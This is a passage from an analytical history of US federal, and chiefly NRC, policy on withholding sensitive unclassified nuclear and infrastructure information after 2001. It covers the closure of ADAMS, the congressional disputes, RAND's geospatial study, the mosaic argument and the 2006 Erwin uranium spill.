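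The NRC had already restored some information because of public demand. In November 2001 Fred Giffels wrote to the agency about how the loss of its daily reactor status report was affecting small business, and Senator Strom Thurmond raised the same issue the following March. By the end of that month the agency had decided to restore the report, though without its column of reasons and comments. The final memo, which Reyes later attached to a reply to Congress (*Review of NRC's Handling of Sensitive Unclassified Information Following September 11, 2001*, 2006), attributed the return of the status report and a few other categories to large public interest. The other restored categories included inspection findings, and defects that the mock attacks had exposed and owners had since corrected.

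Two decisions in 2002 mattered later. The staff would not systematically review what was already widely available in ADAMS, and when the commission approved the criteria on 28 May, it ordered only a "limited audit" of the library. Writing for the commission, Vietti-Cook (2002) told the staff in *Staff Requirements* that they could search ADAMS for a few sensitive words or phrases from the withheld documents, a method poorly suited to finding floor plans. The commissioners also asked their lawyers to refine and expand the criteria for SGI, which led to the long rulemaking that ended in 2008.

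### How the threshold fell

Travers sent the commission a third memo, COMSECY-03-0036, in July 2003. His staff had found the 2002 criteria workable and wanted mainly to clarify them. They also proposed that the NRC usually release information about which combinations of failures most threaten a reactor, since much of it was already public and the agency was using it in more and more of its decisions.

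The commission had only three members by then, and Diaz was its chairman. He rejected the proposal and again asked for a "could be useful" or "could reasonably be expected" standard. This time Edward McGaffigan sided with him, reversing his own 2002 position in a vote on Travers (2003), *Update on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*.

McGaffigan's main reason was that other agencies had already acted. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates dams and power lines, had begun to protect information that "could be useful" to a person planning an attack. The Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration had also issued broad rules. Consistency has some value, because a dam upstream of a reactor appears in the files of both FERC and the NRC, and one agency achieves little by withholding what the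 other publishes. But usefulness was only one of four conditions that a document had to meet under FERC's definition. The document also had to be exempt from mandatory disclosure under FOIA and do more than give a facility's location. The NRC borrowed the phrase about usefulness but left out the FOIA condition.

McGaffigan also argued that the NRC was putting information into ADAMS that it should clearly have withheld. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists had sent the staff several examples, particularly details of emergency response, which McGaffigan thought met even the existing "would clearly be useful" standard. If so, these details suggest that the staff had misapplied the 2002 test, or that the test's list of examples should have mentioned emergency response, not that the threshold was too high. He asked the agency to circulate the mistakes so that nobody would repeat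 them, which seems a better remedy than lowering the threshold.

On 7 May 2004 the commission told the staff to withhold whatever "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to potential adversaries. The detailed guidance, which covered only power reactors, followed on 19 October in SECY-04-0191, from Luis Reyes, the new executive director.

Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, asked the staff to consider what kinds of attack the information might help and how much harm such an attack could do. He also asked them to consider how well the plant's security programme already protected the equipment, whether an attacker could find the same facts in a textbook or on the internet, and whether the licensee or another agency was likely to release the information anyway. In his examples, an analysis of whether a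 building can withstand high winds is public, but an analysis of whether it can withstand an explosive charge is not. General site drawings showing what anyone can see from the road are public, but drawings showing which room holds which equipment are not.

Most subjects on his list are marked "uncontrolled", meaning that the staff could release papers on them without special review. These included the reactor and its cooling system, instruments, test programmes, accident analyses and quality assurance. In practice, the guidance was therefore much more open than Travers's draft of 2001, even though the threshold was low again.

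It was also more open than the list Diaz sent Markey six weeks later. Diaz listed documents with map coordinates among those that had not been made public again, but Reyes wanted to release coordinates because anyone could look them up. Reyes also treated some risk notebooks as public, and they appear to be the same ones that Diaz listed as withdrawn. Diaz was most likely describing the decisions of 2001 and 2002. If so, he did not tell Markey which of those decisions his own staff no longer supported.

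Reyes acknowledged that this kind of secrecy could achieve little. Withholding design information might hinder an attacker, he wrote, but how much would depend on the attacker's education and skill. Sometimes it would be wiser to assume that the information was out and strengthen the plant's security. Tight restrictions could even harm safety if they led people at a plant to share less with one another. The assessments rested "largely on staff judgments". He expected the volume of withheld material to keep growing.

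All three commissioners approved the guidance, and Vietti-Cook sent their decision to the staff on 9 November (*Staff Requirements*, 2004). Their individual comments are in *Commission Voting Record* (Vietti-Cook, 2004). Merrifield urged the staff to write documents so that as much as possible could be public. McGaffigan noted that no law requires the NRC to publish sensitive unclassified papers on its own initiative, and thought it should not publish them if they could be useful to an adversary. When someone requested such a paper under FOIA, he wanted the staff to continue withholding it under any applicable exemptions.

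Before 2001, much of the public's access to NRC documents depended on the agency's habit of releasing them without being asked. As McGaffigan pointed out, the agency had no legal duty to do this, so it could stop, one document at a time, without a new law or a public rulemaking.

The standard was still in place in June 2015, when a commission with entirely different members voted unanimously for a staff paper on reviewing documents for release under the guidance for sensitive unclassified information (Vietti-Cook, 2015, *Commission Voting Record*).

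### The library closes

While the commissioners were considering Reyes's paper, television reporters found floor plans in ADAMS that the earlier reviews had missed. Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004) described reports by CNN and NBC News that the plans were of hospitals, universities and businesses that store radioactive materials. NBC sent camera crews to some of the buildings to show how close they could get. The worry, according to CBS News' *NRC Cleans Up Web Act*, was a "dirty bomb", which would scatter radioactive material taken from medical or industrial equipment.

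On Friday 22 October 2004 NRC staff briefed the commissioners' offices. The following Monday the agency closed ADAMS to the public, along with its electronic file of hearing documents and the staff's papers on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. ADAMS held hundreds of thousands of documents and grew by about 200 a day, and Diaz told Markey that the staff had no immediate way to remove only the suspect ones.

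The low threshold had been in force since May, so the "clear and significant" test cannot be the only cause of the lapse. The 2001 review had concentrated on power reactors and fuel plants, and the 2002 policy had required only a keyword search of documents already in ADAMS. Both could easily have missed hospital floor plans.

Lochbaum (2004) wrote to the commissioners the next day, in *Unbelievable, Unfair, Unwarranted, Unacceptable NRC Action*, that he supported the review. He reminded them that his group had often reported unsuitable papers in ADAMS, which the NRC had usually removed. But he objected to closing the library while the review went on. After the attacks the agency had carried out a "top-to-bottom" review of security at nuclear plants and had found weaknesses. In April 2003 it had given the owners until October 2004 to correct them, without requiring any reactor to close in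 the meantime. He argued that if the risk of an attack was low enough for 103 reactors to run with known weaknesses, it was low enough for the public to go on reading documents.

The comparison is fair but not exact. Closing 103 reactors would have cut off a large part of the country's electricity, while a closed library can reopen in weeks. National television had also just reported what was in ADAMS, which made the files more dangerous than they had been a week earlier. But Lochbaum's argument does show that the companies would have borne much of the cost of closing the reactors, whereas closing the library burdened people outside the industry.

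He therefore asked the NRC to suspend all non-essential licensing cases until ADAMS reopened. The agency had said it would still announce new applications in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, but he replied that an announcement does not help people who cannot read the application. He cited a case about using plutonium-based fuel at Catawba, in which the UCS was helping an environmental group. The company had changed its security plan without telling the group, although the rules of the case required it to. Edwin Lyman of the UCS learned of the change only because he found the covering letter in ADAMS.

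The NRC restored access in stages. It returned the papers on the waste repository on 3 November, and by 16 November it had added hearing documents on reactors and on two cases about nuclear materials. It restored a large number of reactor papers in early December, as it announced on the 7th. Documents on hospitals, universities and other users of radioactive materials were to take longer, and Diaz did not expect the staff to finish the whole review until 2005. Meanwhile, people who needed a paper to meet a deadline could ask the document room for it, and the staff would decide case by case.

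The agency also stated its test more loosely to the public than the commissioners had to the staff. In the November announcement, Diaz promised to withhold anything that "could be useful, or could reasonably be expected to be useful, to a terrorist". Almost any fact about a building could be useful to someone who wants to attack it, so the phrase "could be useful" makes "could reasonably be expected to be useful" redundant.

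### Markey's questions

Markey had been asking about the withdrawals since October 2001. On 15 November 2001 he asked the NRC for a list of the documents it had taken off its website and the reason for each removal. The agency replied the following March that it would send him a list of categories once its review was over, but it never did. On 29 October 2004, four days after ADAMS closed, he asked again and added six other questions.

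Diaz apologised for an "inadvertent failure" and supplied the categories, three years after the original request. He explained them all in one sentence, saying that terrorists could reasonably be expected to find some of the documents useful. Markey still did not get a list of documents. He had also asked for a list of the latest removals, and Diaz promised him categories again, this time in 2005.

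Markey had heard that at least one commissioner learned of the ADAMS closure only after it had happened, and he asked how each had voted. Diaz answered that the commission had decided after consulting the staff, and did not mention any votes. Markey also recalled that the NRC had kept arguments about terrorism out of licensing hearings because it considered such attacks too speculative. He asked whether it now thought that terrorists with access to ADAMS posed a greater threat than the attacks it had refused to discuss. Diaz replied that the commission had not directly compared the two. He said its 2002 ruling concerned only whether environmental law required it to consider worst-case attacks, and that both decisions served public safety.

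That answer is legally defensible, because what an environmental review must contain is a separate question from what a website should show. The two decisions are still in tension, since the NRC considered the risk of an attack serious enough to close the library but did not have to discuss it with the neighbours of a proposed plant.

Diaz assured Markey that companies had no access to ADAMS that the public lacked. This was probably true, but it mattered less than it sounds, because a licensee already had the papers on its own plant, while an intervenor who wanted to challenge the company had to get them from the NRC.

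In March 2005 Markey accused the agency of a "disturbing pattern" of withholding important information from Congress, the press and the public. He asked its inspector general, Hubert Bell, to investigate, according to Government Executive's *Lawmaker slams NRC over access to information* (2005). Markey accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but he complained that the NRC was restricting papers it should release. He also complained that it had let proceedings continue when people outside the industry could not get the documents they needed to take part. Diaz had partly conceded the point about proceedings the previous December, when he wrote that some cases might need longer schedules. Markey could hardly name the papers that the NRC should have released, because it had never told him which ones it had removed.

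### One paper, two tests

Under Section 147, disclosure must be likely to do significant harm by significantly raising the chance of theft or sabotage, and the NRC may impose only the minimum restrictions. The 2004 useful-to-an-adversary standard requires only that an attacker could reasonably be expected to find the information useful. Reyes told the staff to consider how much harm might follow, but he set no minimum level of harm.

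The people who decide also differ. Section 147 gives the decision to the commission, which must act by regulation or order, and an official must put their name on each SGI document. Under SECY-04-0191, the commissioners approved a framework and left decisions on individual papers to staff in each office. Licensees could also ask the NRC to withhold what they submitted. The agency treated these requests much like trade-secret claims, but waived the sworn statement that companies must normally supply with such claims.

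A reader can challenge a refusal in court under either standard, but the looser one makes it harder to reach court. Section 147 expressly allows a judge to review the NRC's finding. The NRC can keep a paper out of ADAMS without making a comparable finding. A reader must first learn that the paper exists, request it under FOIA and wait for a refusal, and the agency needs one of the nine exemptions only when it refuses. The Attorney General had announced in October 2001 that the Department of Justice would defend refusals that had a sound factual and legal basis, and Travers passed this on to the staff.

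The NRC must send Congress a report justifying each new regulation or order on SGI. It has no such duty under the looser standard. Markey's letters served as a kind of substitute and led to a list of categories after three years.

The table puts five documents through both tests, using the NRC's SGI regulations as they stood in 2004 and Reyes's guidance of that October.

| Document | Section 147 | Useful-to-an-adversary standard |
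|---|---|---|
| Guards' patrol schedule | Secret | Does not arise, as SGI rules already apply |
| Detailed drawing of equipment, doors and stairs | Usually not covered | Secret |
| Emergency plan | Mostly not covered | Not public until someone asks and staff review it |
| Daily plant status report | Not covered | Public, except for current weaknesses |
| Quantity of spent fuel in a shipment | Public, by order of Congress | Secret on the wording alone |

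Withholding patrol schedules is easy to justify under the statute alone. The regulations named them specifically, and someone who knew when the guards would pass would have a much better chance of getting in.

The two tests differ most over layout drawings. Section 147 mentions the location of vital equipment, so Congress gave the NRC the power to protect some of these drawings. But the regulations covered only documents that explicitly identified the equipment as vital for security purposes. An ordinary engineering drawing that showed a diesel generator in a particular room did not qualify. To include it, the commission would have had to change its rules, find that release would significantly raise the likelihood of sabotage, and report to Congress. Under the 2004 standard, a staff member could simply withhold the drawing. The security argument for doing so is good, since Reyes thought that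 the locations of components at a particular plant were among the few things an attacker could not easily find elsewhere.

Emergency plans are mostly instructions for local officials and residents to follow in an accident, and few pages are about guarding the plant. The SGI regulations would cover a few details, such as how many police would respond to an attack and how soon they would arrive. Reyes expected that most emergency planning papers would turn out not to be sensitive. Yet the staff were to mark every one of them non-public when it arrived, and to review it only if someone asked. Evacuation routes stayed public, but the presumption for emergency plans was now the reverse of the one in 2002, when the staff had to release a paper if the balance was uncertain.

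Unlike the other four papers, the daily status report contains information that is dangerous only for a limited time. Section 147 clearly does not cover its power levels, which reveal no security measure. A note that a plant's backup pump is out of service could help an attacker choose a day to attack, but only until the pump is repaired. Reyes chose to delay the release of such details until they no longer described the plant. Section 147 has no equivalent for safety equipment, and in this case the looser test gave a more sensible result than either permanent secrecy or immediate release.

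The 2004 standard makes no exceptions for information that the public is entitled to know even if an adversary could use it. Congress had made such an exception in 1980, when it denied the NRC the power under the Atomic Energy Act to prohibit disclosure of the quantities in spent fuel shipments. The amount of spent fuel on a truck could plainly help someone choose a target, because it bears on how much radioactive material an attack could release. Travers's 2001 draft would have withheld the quantities that companies held on their sites for much the same reason. But Congress had decided that people along the route were entitled to know what was being shipped, and the regulations that Reyes attached to his paper repeated that the shipment quantities were public. Under the 2004 standard, the staff decided whether anything else in the files deserved an exception.

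## Removing documents that were already public

The NRC knew when it began withdrawing documents that copies were available elsewhere. On 4 October 2001, about a week before it shut its website, the agency told its staff that it was deleting emergency plans for particular plants and the plant information books from the site and from ADAMS. The notice, NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001), acknowledged that anyone could still get the documents on microfiche or paper from many other places around the country, but said that because of the attacks the agency would no longer make them "conveniently available".

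An attacker or a neighbour of the plant could therefore still find an emergency plan, but it would take more work. The effect of such a withdrawal depends on how much the extra work matters to each of them.

### The copies in the libraries

Most of the libraries that had housed the NRC's local document rooms had owned the old collections since 1999. Travers reminded the commissioners in April 2002 that papers outside the agency's control might stay public. His staff had been asking the owners of outside websites to take sensitive material down voluntarily, but had not asked the libraries to do the same.

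In October 2006 Representative Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, asked why. Reyes acknowledged that the former local rooms held a limited number of papers that the agency would now withhold. He thought an attacker would get little from them, because they were old and the plants had since strengthened their security. None was Safeguards Information, and recovering them would be expensive and might not work.

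While the NRC's regional offices were checking what had happened to the library collections, an NRC employee removed the one at the public library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick plant. The agency promptly returned it. Reyes explained that the removal had broken agency policy and would have kept people from seeing legitimate, non-sensitive documents.

Gordon also asked why, if the papers were harmless enough to leave in libraries, the NRC had not put them back in ADAMS. Reyes answered that the agency could not realistically recover documents that had been public for decades, so it had concentrated on recent information in its own electronic systems. He did not claim that the agency had changed its mind about how sensitive the papers were.

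That is a reasonable use of staff time, and for most papers it is consistent, since most of what the libraries hold was never in ADAMS. But Reyes's points about age and better security concern how much harm a paper could do, so they apply equally to an old emergency plan whether it is on film or online, though one may be easier to get than the other.

### What other agencies took down

Other agencies faced the same problem with less preparation. According to OMB Watch's *Right-to-Know Update* (2002), the government still had no official policy on removals more than five months after the attacks, and in most agencies lower-level staff were deciding what to take down.

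The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the risk management plans that every facility using or storing extremely hazardous chemicals must file. The plans explain how a facility prevents accidental releases, how it would respond to one, and what a release could do to people nearby. Much of the controversy concerned the worst-case scenarios, which had never been on the web. Congress had already blocked online access to them after the FBI suggested that terrorists could use them, according to Government Technology's *An End to Easy Access*, and had confined them to 50 reading rooms, according to OMB Watch. OMB Watch kept summaries of the plans on its own website, so part of what the EPA withdrew was still easy to find.

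The EPA's Region 7 office deleted lists of drinking-water intakes and regulated pipelines from its emergency plan, while Regions 3 and 6 left similar plans online.

The Department of Transportation's pipeline safety office closed public access to its national pipeline maps. Community groups objected that residents need the maps to learn about uninspected pipelines, and cited children killed near one in Washington state.

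Some removals are harder to defend. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal health agency, withdrew a report that found security at chemical plants ranged from fair to very poor. The report did not describe any individual plant, and OMB Watch used Google to find two copies on other websites. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which makes maps for the military, removed several press articles about itself that the publishers still had online, including one that a newspaper was selling for $1.95.

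Only the US Geological Survey seriously tried to eliminate the copies. On 12 October 2001, at its request, the Government Printing Office told librarians at 335 federal depository libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about the sources of large public water supplies, which included maps of dams and reservoirs. FBI agents then visited some libraries in Arkansas to check that the discs were gone and ask who had used them. Kipp (2002) reported in *Researchers Stymied by Block on Government Documents* that Katherine Lins of the Survey said someone could use the disc to damage the water supply. According to Kipp, this was the only time the government had asked the depository libraries to remove something over security concerns.

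Bradley and McDermott (2002) wrote in *Restricting access to government information*, for the American Library Association, that agencies could have cut the sensitive details out of most of the withdrawn material and returned the rest. They made an exception for the CD-ROM, because nobody could edit it once the libraries had it. But destroying it could not hide what local people already knew. A Missouri state senator who wanted to exempt utilities from disclosure said that Springfield's water system was an open lake, which any resident could have told an attacker.

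### The White House memo and the attempt at one system

The White House gave agencies general instructions on 19 March 2002, six months after the attacks. In *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), Andrew Card, President Bush's chief of staff, reminded them that they had to protect any government information, whatever its age, that could reasonably be expected to help someone develop or use such weapons. Agencies had 90 days to report on how they were doing this, according to *Federal agencies told to protect 'sensitive but unclassified' records* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002).

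Officials from the Justice Department and the office that oversees classification attached guidance to the memo. It covered classified papers, papers that agencies had declassified or never classified, and information that was "sensitive but unclassified". Agencies were to decide case by case whether to protect this last kind, weighing the benefits of openly exchanging scientific and technical information. In *Let the People Know the Facts*, a study of the removals, the law librarian Mart (2005) points out that this let each agency decide for itself what was sensitive. The Centers for Disease Control, for example, created 27 categories.

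In *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Aftergood and Kelly (2002) argued that the policy was bad because nobody knew what "sensitive" meant. An agency could judge a document sensitive because it revealed a controversial programme. They proposed letting people appeal to a panel outside the agency, as they already could for classified documents. The interagency panel that heard those appeals had ruled against its own member agencies in 80 per cent of its cases.

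In November 2010 President Obama issued Executive Order 13556, which was meant to replace the scattered labels with a single category, Controlled Unclassified Information, overseen by the National Archives. An agency could use the label only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy called for protecting that kind of information, and not where there was significant doubt about whether the label applied. The label by itself was to have no bearing on a FOIA request. This largely answered the complaint that "sensitive" had no definition. But the order covered how agencies mark and handle documents, and did not require them to restore documents they had taken off their websites.

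### The National Archives and the 2006 audit

In November 2001 the Archives' own staff had begun a "records of concern" programme to find and withdraw historical papers that might help terrorists. By 2007 they had removed about 1.1 million pages, some more than a century old, according to an Associated Press story in the Hawaiian newspaper The Garden Island. They sometimes removed entire boxes without much review. Steve Tilley, who ran the programme, said they could not take the time and did not always have the expertise.

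In a separate set of withdrawals that began in 1999, the CIA, the Air Force and others took records off the open shelves because they believed the records were still classified. After the historian Matthew Aid complained and supplied examples, the Information Security Oversight Office counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records and examined a sample of 1,353 for its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006). It concluded that 64 per cent of the sample contained information that properly remained classified, 24 per cent clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12 per cent were questionable.

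Even correct withdrawals did not always protect information. The auditors found that agencies often removed a record because the rules allowed it, without considering whether they should. Some of the information was already in the government's published volumes of diplomatic history or in the CIA's public database. Removing an old record could also increase the damage by drawing attention to it. In one collection, the CIA withdrew records that contained no secrets in order to disguise the ones that did.

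In 1994, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) approved the release of 134 documents at the Eisenhower library. After the library searched for records of concern in 2002, FEMA reclassified two of the 134 documents in full and the other 132 in part. The rules at the time forbade agencies to reclassify documents they had properly released. According to History News Network's *Archives OK'd Removing Records, Kept Quiet*, the National Archives agreed in 2002 to keep quiet about intelligence agencies' role in removing CIA and Pentagon records, partly to avoid complaints from researchers.

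After the audit, the agencies agreed that the public should be told about each withdrawal and how many records it covered. For the last three months of 2006, the National Archives listed one withdrawal, of a single page by the Air Force.

The audit does not measure mistakes in the removals from agency websites, because it covered classified information, mostly in papers decades old. But the reviewers who withdrew those papers had written definitions and guides, and a quarter of the sampled withdrawals were still clearly wrong. The web staff who took down pipeline maps and chemical plans had no such definitions or guides, so there is no reason to expect that they did better.

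### RAND's count

The RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the government, checked one kind of unclassified material more systematically in *Mapping the Risks*. The study covered geospatial information, meaning anything that shows where a place is or describes its features. The mapping agency that had removed the press articles, by then renamed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, paid for the study, and the Geological Survey was its partner.

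RAND first worked through imagined attacks on many kinds of target to learn what an attacker needs to know. Separately, other researchers searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and found 465 programmes and offices that published geospatial information. From these they picked 629 databases that looked most likely to contain something sensitive, so the results probably overstate the danger in federal databases generally.

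Initially, 493 of the 629 databases seemed to contain something relevant. The specialists in attacks then ranked them and judged that only 36 were potentially useful and none was critical (necessary for an attack to go ahead). The researchers looked for the same facts in more than 300 sources outside the federal government, such as trade journals, county maps and hobbyists' websites. Four databases, fewer than 1 per cent, were both useful and hard to replace. Agencies had already closed all four to the public by the time RAND announced the results in *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004).

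RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn since the attacks, and only four ranked above low in significance. So about nine in ten of the withdrawals protected little or nothing. However, the agencies had withdrawn every database that RAND thought worth a closer look. That partly justifies the hasty removals, but not leaving the other 35 datasets offline for years. RAND accepted that the removals might have been prudent at first, but asked the agencies to reconsider them. Its figure of four is slightly uncertain because passwords kept the researchers from examining two of those databases.

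RAND's example of a harmless database describes the Houchin oil platform, about four miles off the California coast. A federal website showed the platform's position. Withdrawing that page would have hidden nothing, because the position was also on a county map and on commercial nautical charts, which show the platform so that ships can avoid it, and a scuba magazine had pictures.

Any one document matters less because attackers can visit the site, use a bigger bomb or pick another target. RAND therefore expected that withholding information would rarely prevent an attack, though it could add some protection beyond guards and barriers.

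Information for choosing a target is abundant, but the details needed to plan an attack, such as the layout inside a building, are scarce. RAND listed the layout of nuclear plants and their key components as information available from only a few other sources. Its results therefore support the NRC's 2004 guidance, which withheld detailed layout drawings but not map coordinates.

RAND's researchers ranked the databases by judgement and could not test their rankings against real attackers. They also left out new information that someone might create by combining data from several sources, which is the subject of the mosaic argument.

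### The mosaic argument

In March 2005, during a dispute with the National Academies over a report on spent fuel, the NRC's commissioners asked a task force how far they could rely on that argument. Cyr and Reyes (2005), in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*, sent them the answer in May. Karen Cyr was the agency's General Counsel. The argument has four premises:

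1. Each piece of information is harmless by itself, and the agency would normally have to release it.
2. Together, the pieces reveal something harmful that none of them reveals alone.
3. An adversary could find the pieces and put them together.
4. Withholding this piece would prevent that, or make it much harder.

If all four are true, the agency has a reason to withhold a harmless piece.

Courts have accepted the argument that agencies may withhold information because of what it would reveal when combined with other information. They have done so most often in national security cases, though the task force understood that agencies across the government used the argument sparingly. The agency must still show that the combined information falls under one of FOIA's nine exemptions. In *Timken Co. v. U.S. Customs Service* (1980), a court let the government withhold figures for sales between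 a parent company and its subsidiary because someone could combine them with other available information to work out what the goods cost to make. In 2003 another court protected data on cargo inspections at a seaport for a similar reason.

The Timken case is persuasive because the government could name both the secret and the way someone would uncover it. The presidential order on classification sets a similar standard, requiring that the compiled pieces reveal an additional connection that itself deserves classification. RAND also advised agencies to identify pieces by the specific way an attacker would use them. Without such a standard, the argument could justify withholding almost any fact about a plant, since any fact might reveal something when combined with others. The task force weakened the standard slightly by telling staff that they did not need conclusive proof of harm.

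Combining pieces of public information is a danger, and the internet made it worse. The FBI's infrastructure protection centre warned in January 2002 that arcane and seemingly isolated information had become quick and easy to retrieve. RAND found that about 40 per cent of the databases with at least low significance were tools that let a user compare sites, often by bringing several sources together. RAND thought that most of these tools could be duplicated with some simple analysis, so removing them would not necessarily prevent the comparison.

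The task force advised against using the mosaic argument to withhold information that people can readily find, particularly on the internet, because withholding it would not hide it. It also advised staff not to use the argument for information identical to what the agency had already disclosed.

But the task force made an exception for material that is "practically obscure", such as an article in a little-known journal or information that was once public and is now relatively hard to get. The microfiche at a college library might well qualify. An agency can therefore make a document obscure by withdrawing it. If the NRC deleted an emergency plan from ADAMS and the local library later threw out its copy, the agency could argue that the plan no longer counted as public. The task force did not recommend this, but nothing in its guidance rules it out.

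If information appeared in one document in ADAMS, the agency would find it extremely difficult to withhold the same information from another document when someone requested it. This encouraged staff to be cautious early, and the task force thought it better to keep a doubtful paper out of ADAMS. Staff generally judged each paper as a whole at first, so one sensitive page could keep out a hundred ordinary ones. They had to review a paper line by line only if someone filed a FOIA request.

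Outsiders who check on regulators also combine harmless pieces of information, as Lochbaum did with his list of ageing failures. Withholding a piece to hinder an attacker hinders these outsiders too, and none of the four premises covers this. The task force did recognise the harm withholding can do elsewhere in its report, where it noted that terrorists might use evacuation routes but that a plan residents have never seen may not protect them.

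### Making documents harder to collect

The best defence of withdrawing papers that survive elsewhere is that they become harder to consult, as the NRC's phrase "conveniently available" suggests. Someone abroad can search ADAMS free, without giving a name, and look through hundreds of documents in an evening. To read microfiche in Pottstown they have to travel there, ask for it and go through it frame by frame, and a librarian may remember them. The EPA had the same advantage in mind when it considered giving some users limited access to its chemical plans, with what one memo called "a higher level of oversight".

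Delay can also lead an attacker to choose a softer target, which RAND regarded as a reason for modest expectations. But few other attacks could do as much harm as one on a reactor or a spent fuel pool, so the shift would still be a gain from the NRC's point of view.

The extra work of getting removed documents hinders some people more than others. Someone planning an attack needs a document once and can spend months getting it, and RAND expected a careful planner to check the site in person anyway. A resident with a few weeks to comment on a licence may give up. Researchers at the University of Michigan lost access to an EPA database in the middle of a three-year study of hazardous waste facilities. One of them, Robin Saha, told Kipp that they had not planned on having to "cajole for publicly available information".

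Aftergood and Kelly rejected the defence where information is already public. They saw no valid reason to withhold such information and thought that doing so would damage the government's credibility. They also objected that the law did not distinguish between paper and web documents and that nobody had told agencies how to do so. Their objection to withholding public information is right for anything a search engine can find, such as the report on chemical plant security, but it goes too far if "public" includes a single reel of film in a distant library, which does take more effort to obtain.

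The NRC did not always keep the paper copies open to visitors, though the argument from convenience also supports doing so. In an October 2001 notice, it told its Public Document Room not to release the plant information books or the emergency plans. In April 2002 Travers decided not to have librarians review every request for archived papers, because so many of the papers were available elsewhere. But if technical staff identified a sensitive document, the staff of the room would withdraw it. A safety analysis report on microfiche could be withheld entirely because of a few pages.

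Extra effort to remove public documents is most useful for recent, detailed papers about the inside of a plant, which RAND found to be scarce. It is of little use for maps, old plans available on other websites, or general reports about an industry's weaknesses, but these made up a good part of what agencies removed.

### What came back

Some removals lasted only days. On 11 October 2001 the EPA took down a program that simulates how chemicals move through drinking-water pipes, and restored it on 16 October. Its main public database was offline for five days in September. The New York regional office took almost four months to restore more than 50 pages, many of them about the city's watersheds. In April 2002 the agency permanently closed the direct connection that had let outside users write their own searches of the whole database.

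Staff continued to screen documents still missing from ADAMS as people requested them, according to later Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance. By May 2009 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had reposted the technical reports intended for the public. The national pipeline maps were public again, but without details such as exact locations and diameters. A Transportation Department spokesman told ABC News that ordinary citizens would not necessarily need these details and that he knew of no complaints (*Bush-Era Secrecy Still Hiding Gov't Data*, 2009). The Federal Aviation Administration's database of enforcement actions was still missing.

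Gary Bass, who directed OMB Watch, told ABC News that he could not remember a document or database that the government had been right to take down. His view goes a little further than that of RAND, which found four databases that deserved a closer look. Steven Aftergood thought that most removals were made in good faith.

Nobody can say what share of the material returned, because many agencies never recorded what they had removed. When OMB Watch used FOIA to ask for lists, NASA replied that its divisions were still trying to work out what they had removed, and the Department of Energy had stacks of paper it had not yet sorted.

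## Secret orders and the public's right to a hearing

Most of the removals after 2001 made papers harder to find, but people could still learn that the papers existed. Between 2004 and 2007, however, the NRC also withheld most of the announcements telling people when they could object to decisions about two factories that make fuel for the Navy.

Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing on a licence amendment if someone whose interests it may affect asks for one. To use this right, people need a public notice with enough detail to judge whether a decision affects them. The NRC normally publishes the notice in the Federal Register, and anyone who wants a hearing then has a few weeks to explain how the decision harms them and what is wrong with it. If the public cannot read the notice, the deadline passes and the agency can accurately record that no one objected.

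### The Navy's request

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, has supplied the Navy with reactor fuel since the 1960s. By 2004 it was also diluting surplus weapons uranium into fuel for civilian power reactors, a process called down-blending. According to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, it and BWX Technologies of Lynchburg, Virginia, were the only companies licensed by the NRC to make and store highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb.

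In 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors reviewed the NRC's public files on the two plants. Its staff found that scattered facts, put together, could expose weaknesses in the plants' security. On 10 May the office sent the NRC a classified letter with specific examples and asked it to remove the plants' files from public access, as Dale Klein (2007), then the NRC's chairman, later told Congress.

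The mosaic argument was most persuasive here, because the office had combined the pieces itself and could say what they revealed, and because a thief who got into either plant might leave with material for a nuclear weapon.

The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded on 24 August with a memo, SECY-04-0155, two months before the guidance on power reactors (SECY-04-0191). Under the memo, staff were to mark as Official Use Only all future correspondence with the two companies that related to Naval Reactors programmes. The staff also removed 1,740 archived documents from the public library, according to a letter from Representatives Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield in the NRC's files. The staff set this policy themselves and informed the commissioners.

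The memo itself was marked Official Use Only, so the public could not read the rule that kept documents from them. Klein gave Congress five reasons for the marking. One was that the memo referred to the classified letter, which would justify blacking out some paragraphs. Another was that it contained a plan for telling the public about the NRC's policy on access.

### The spill of March 2006

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007) describes a leak in the down-blending building on 6 March 2006. Workers were preparing to move a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, which the plant had never put into operation. They opened and drained its filters but did not reseal the system tightly. During the next transfer of highly enriched uranium solution, about 35 litres leaked into the glovebox, ran out through its drains and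 spread across the floor. Workers had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but their supervisors had assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing. This time a supervisor saw yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

The danger was a chain reaction. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a shallow puddle, most neutrons escape through the surface first. In a deeper, more compact volume, fewer escape, and with enough uranium the reaction sustains itself, a state called criticality, and gives off intense radiation. Plants normally prevent this by limiting how much uranium is in any one place and by using vessels of a safe shape, as World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* explains.

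Neither precaution protected the places the liquid could reach in Erwin. The glovebox could hold a critical volume, and nothing in it stopped solution from building up. The plant's safety analysis had overlooked an elevator pit in the floor outside. The puddle came within four feet of the pit, according to a letter from two congressmen quoted in the New York Times article *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Wald, 2007). A company spokesman told Wald that the pit belonged to something more like a dumbwaiter.

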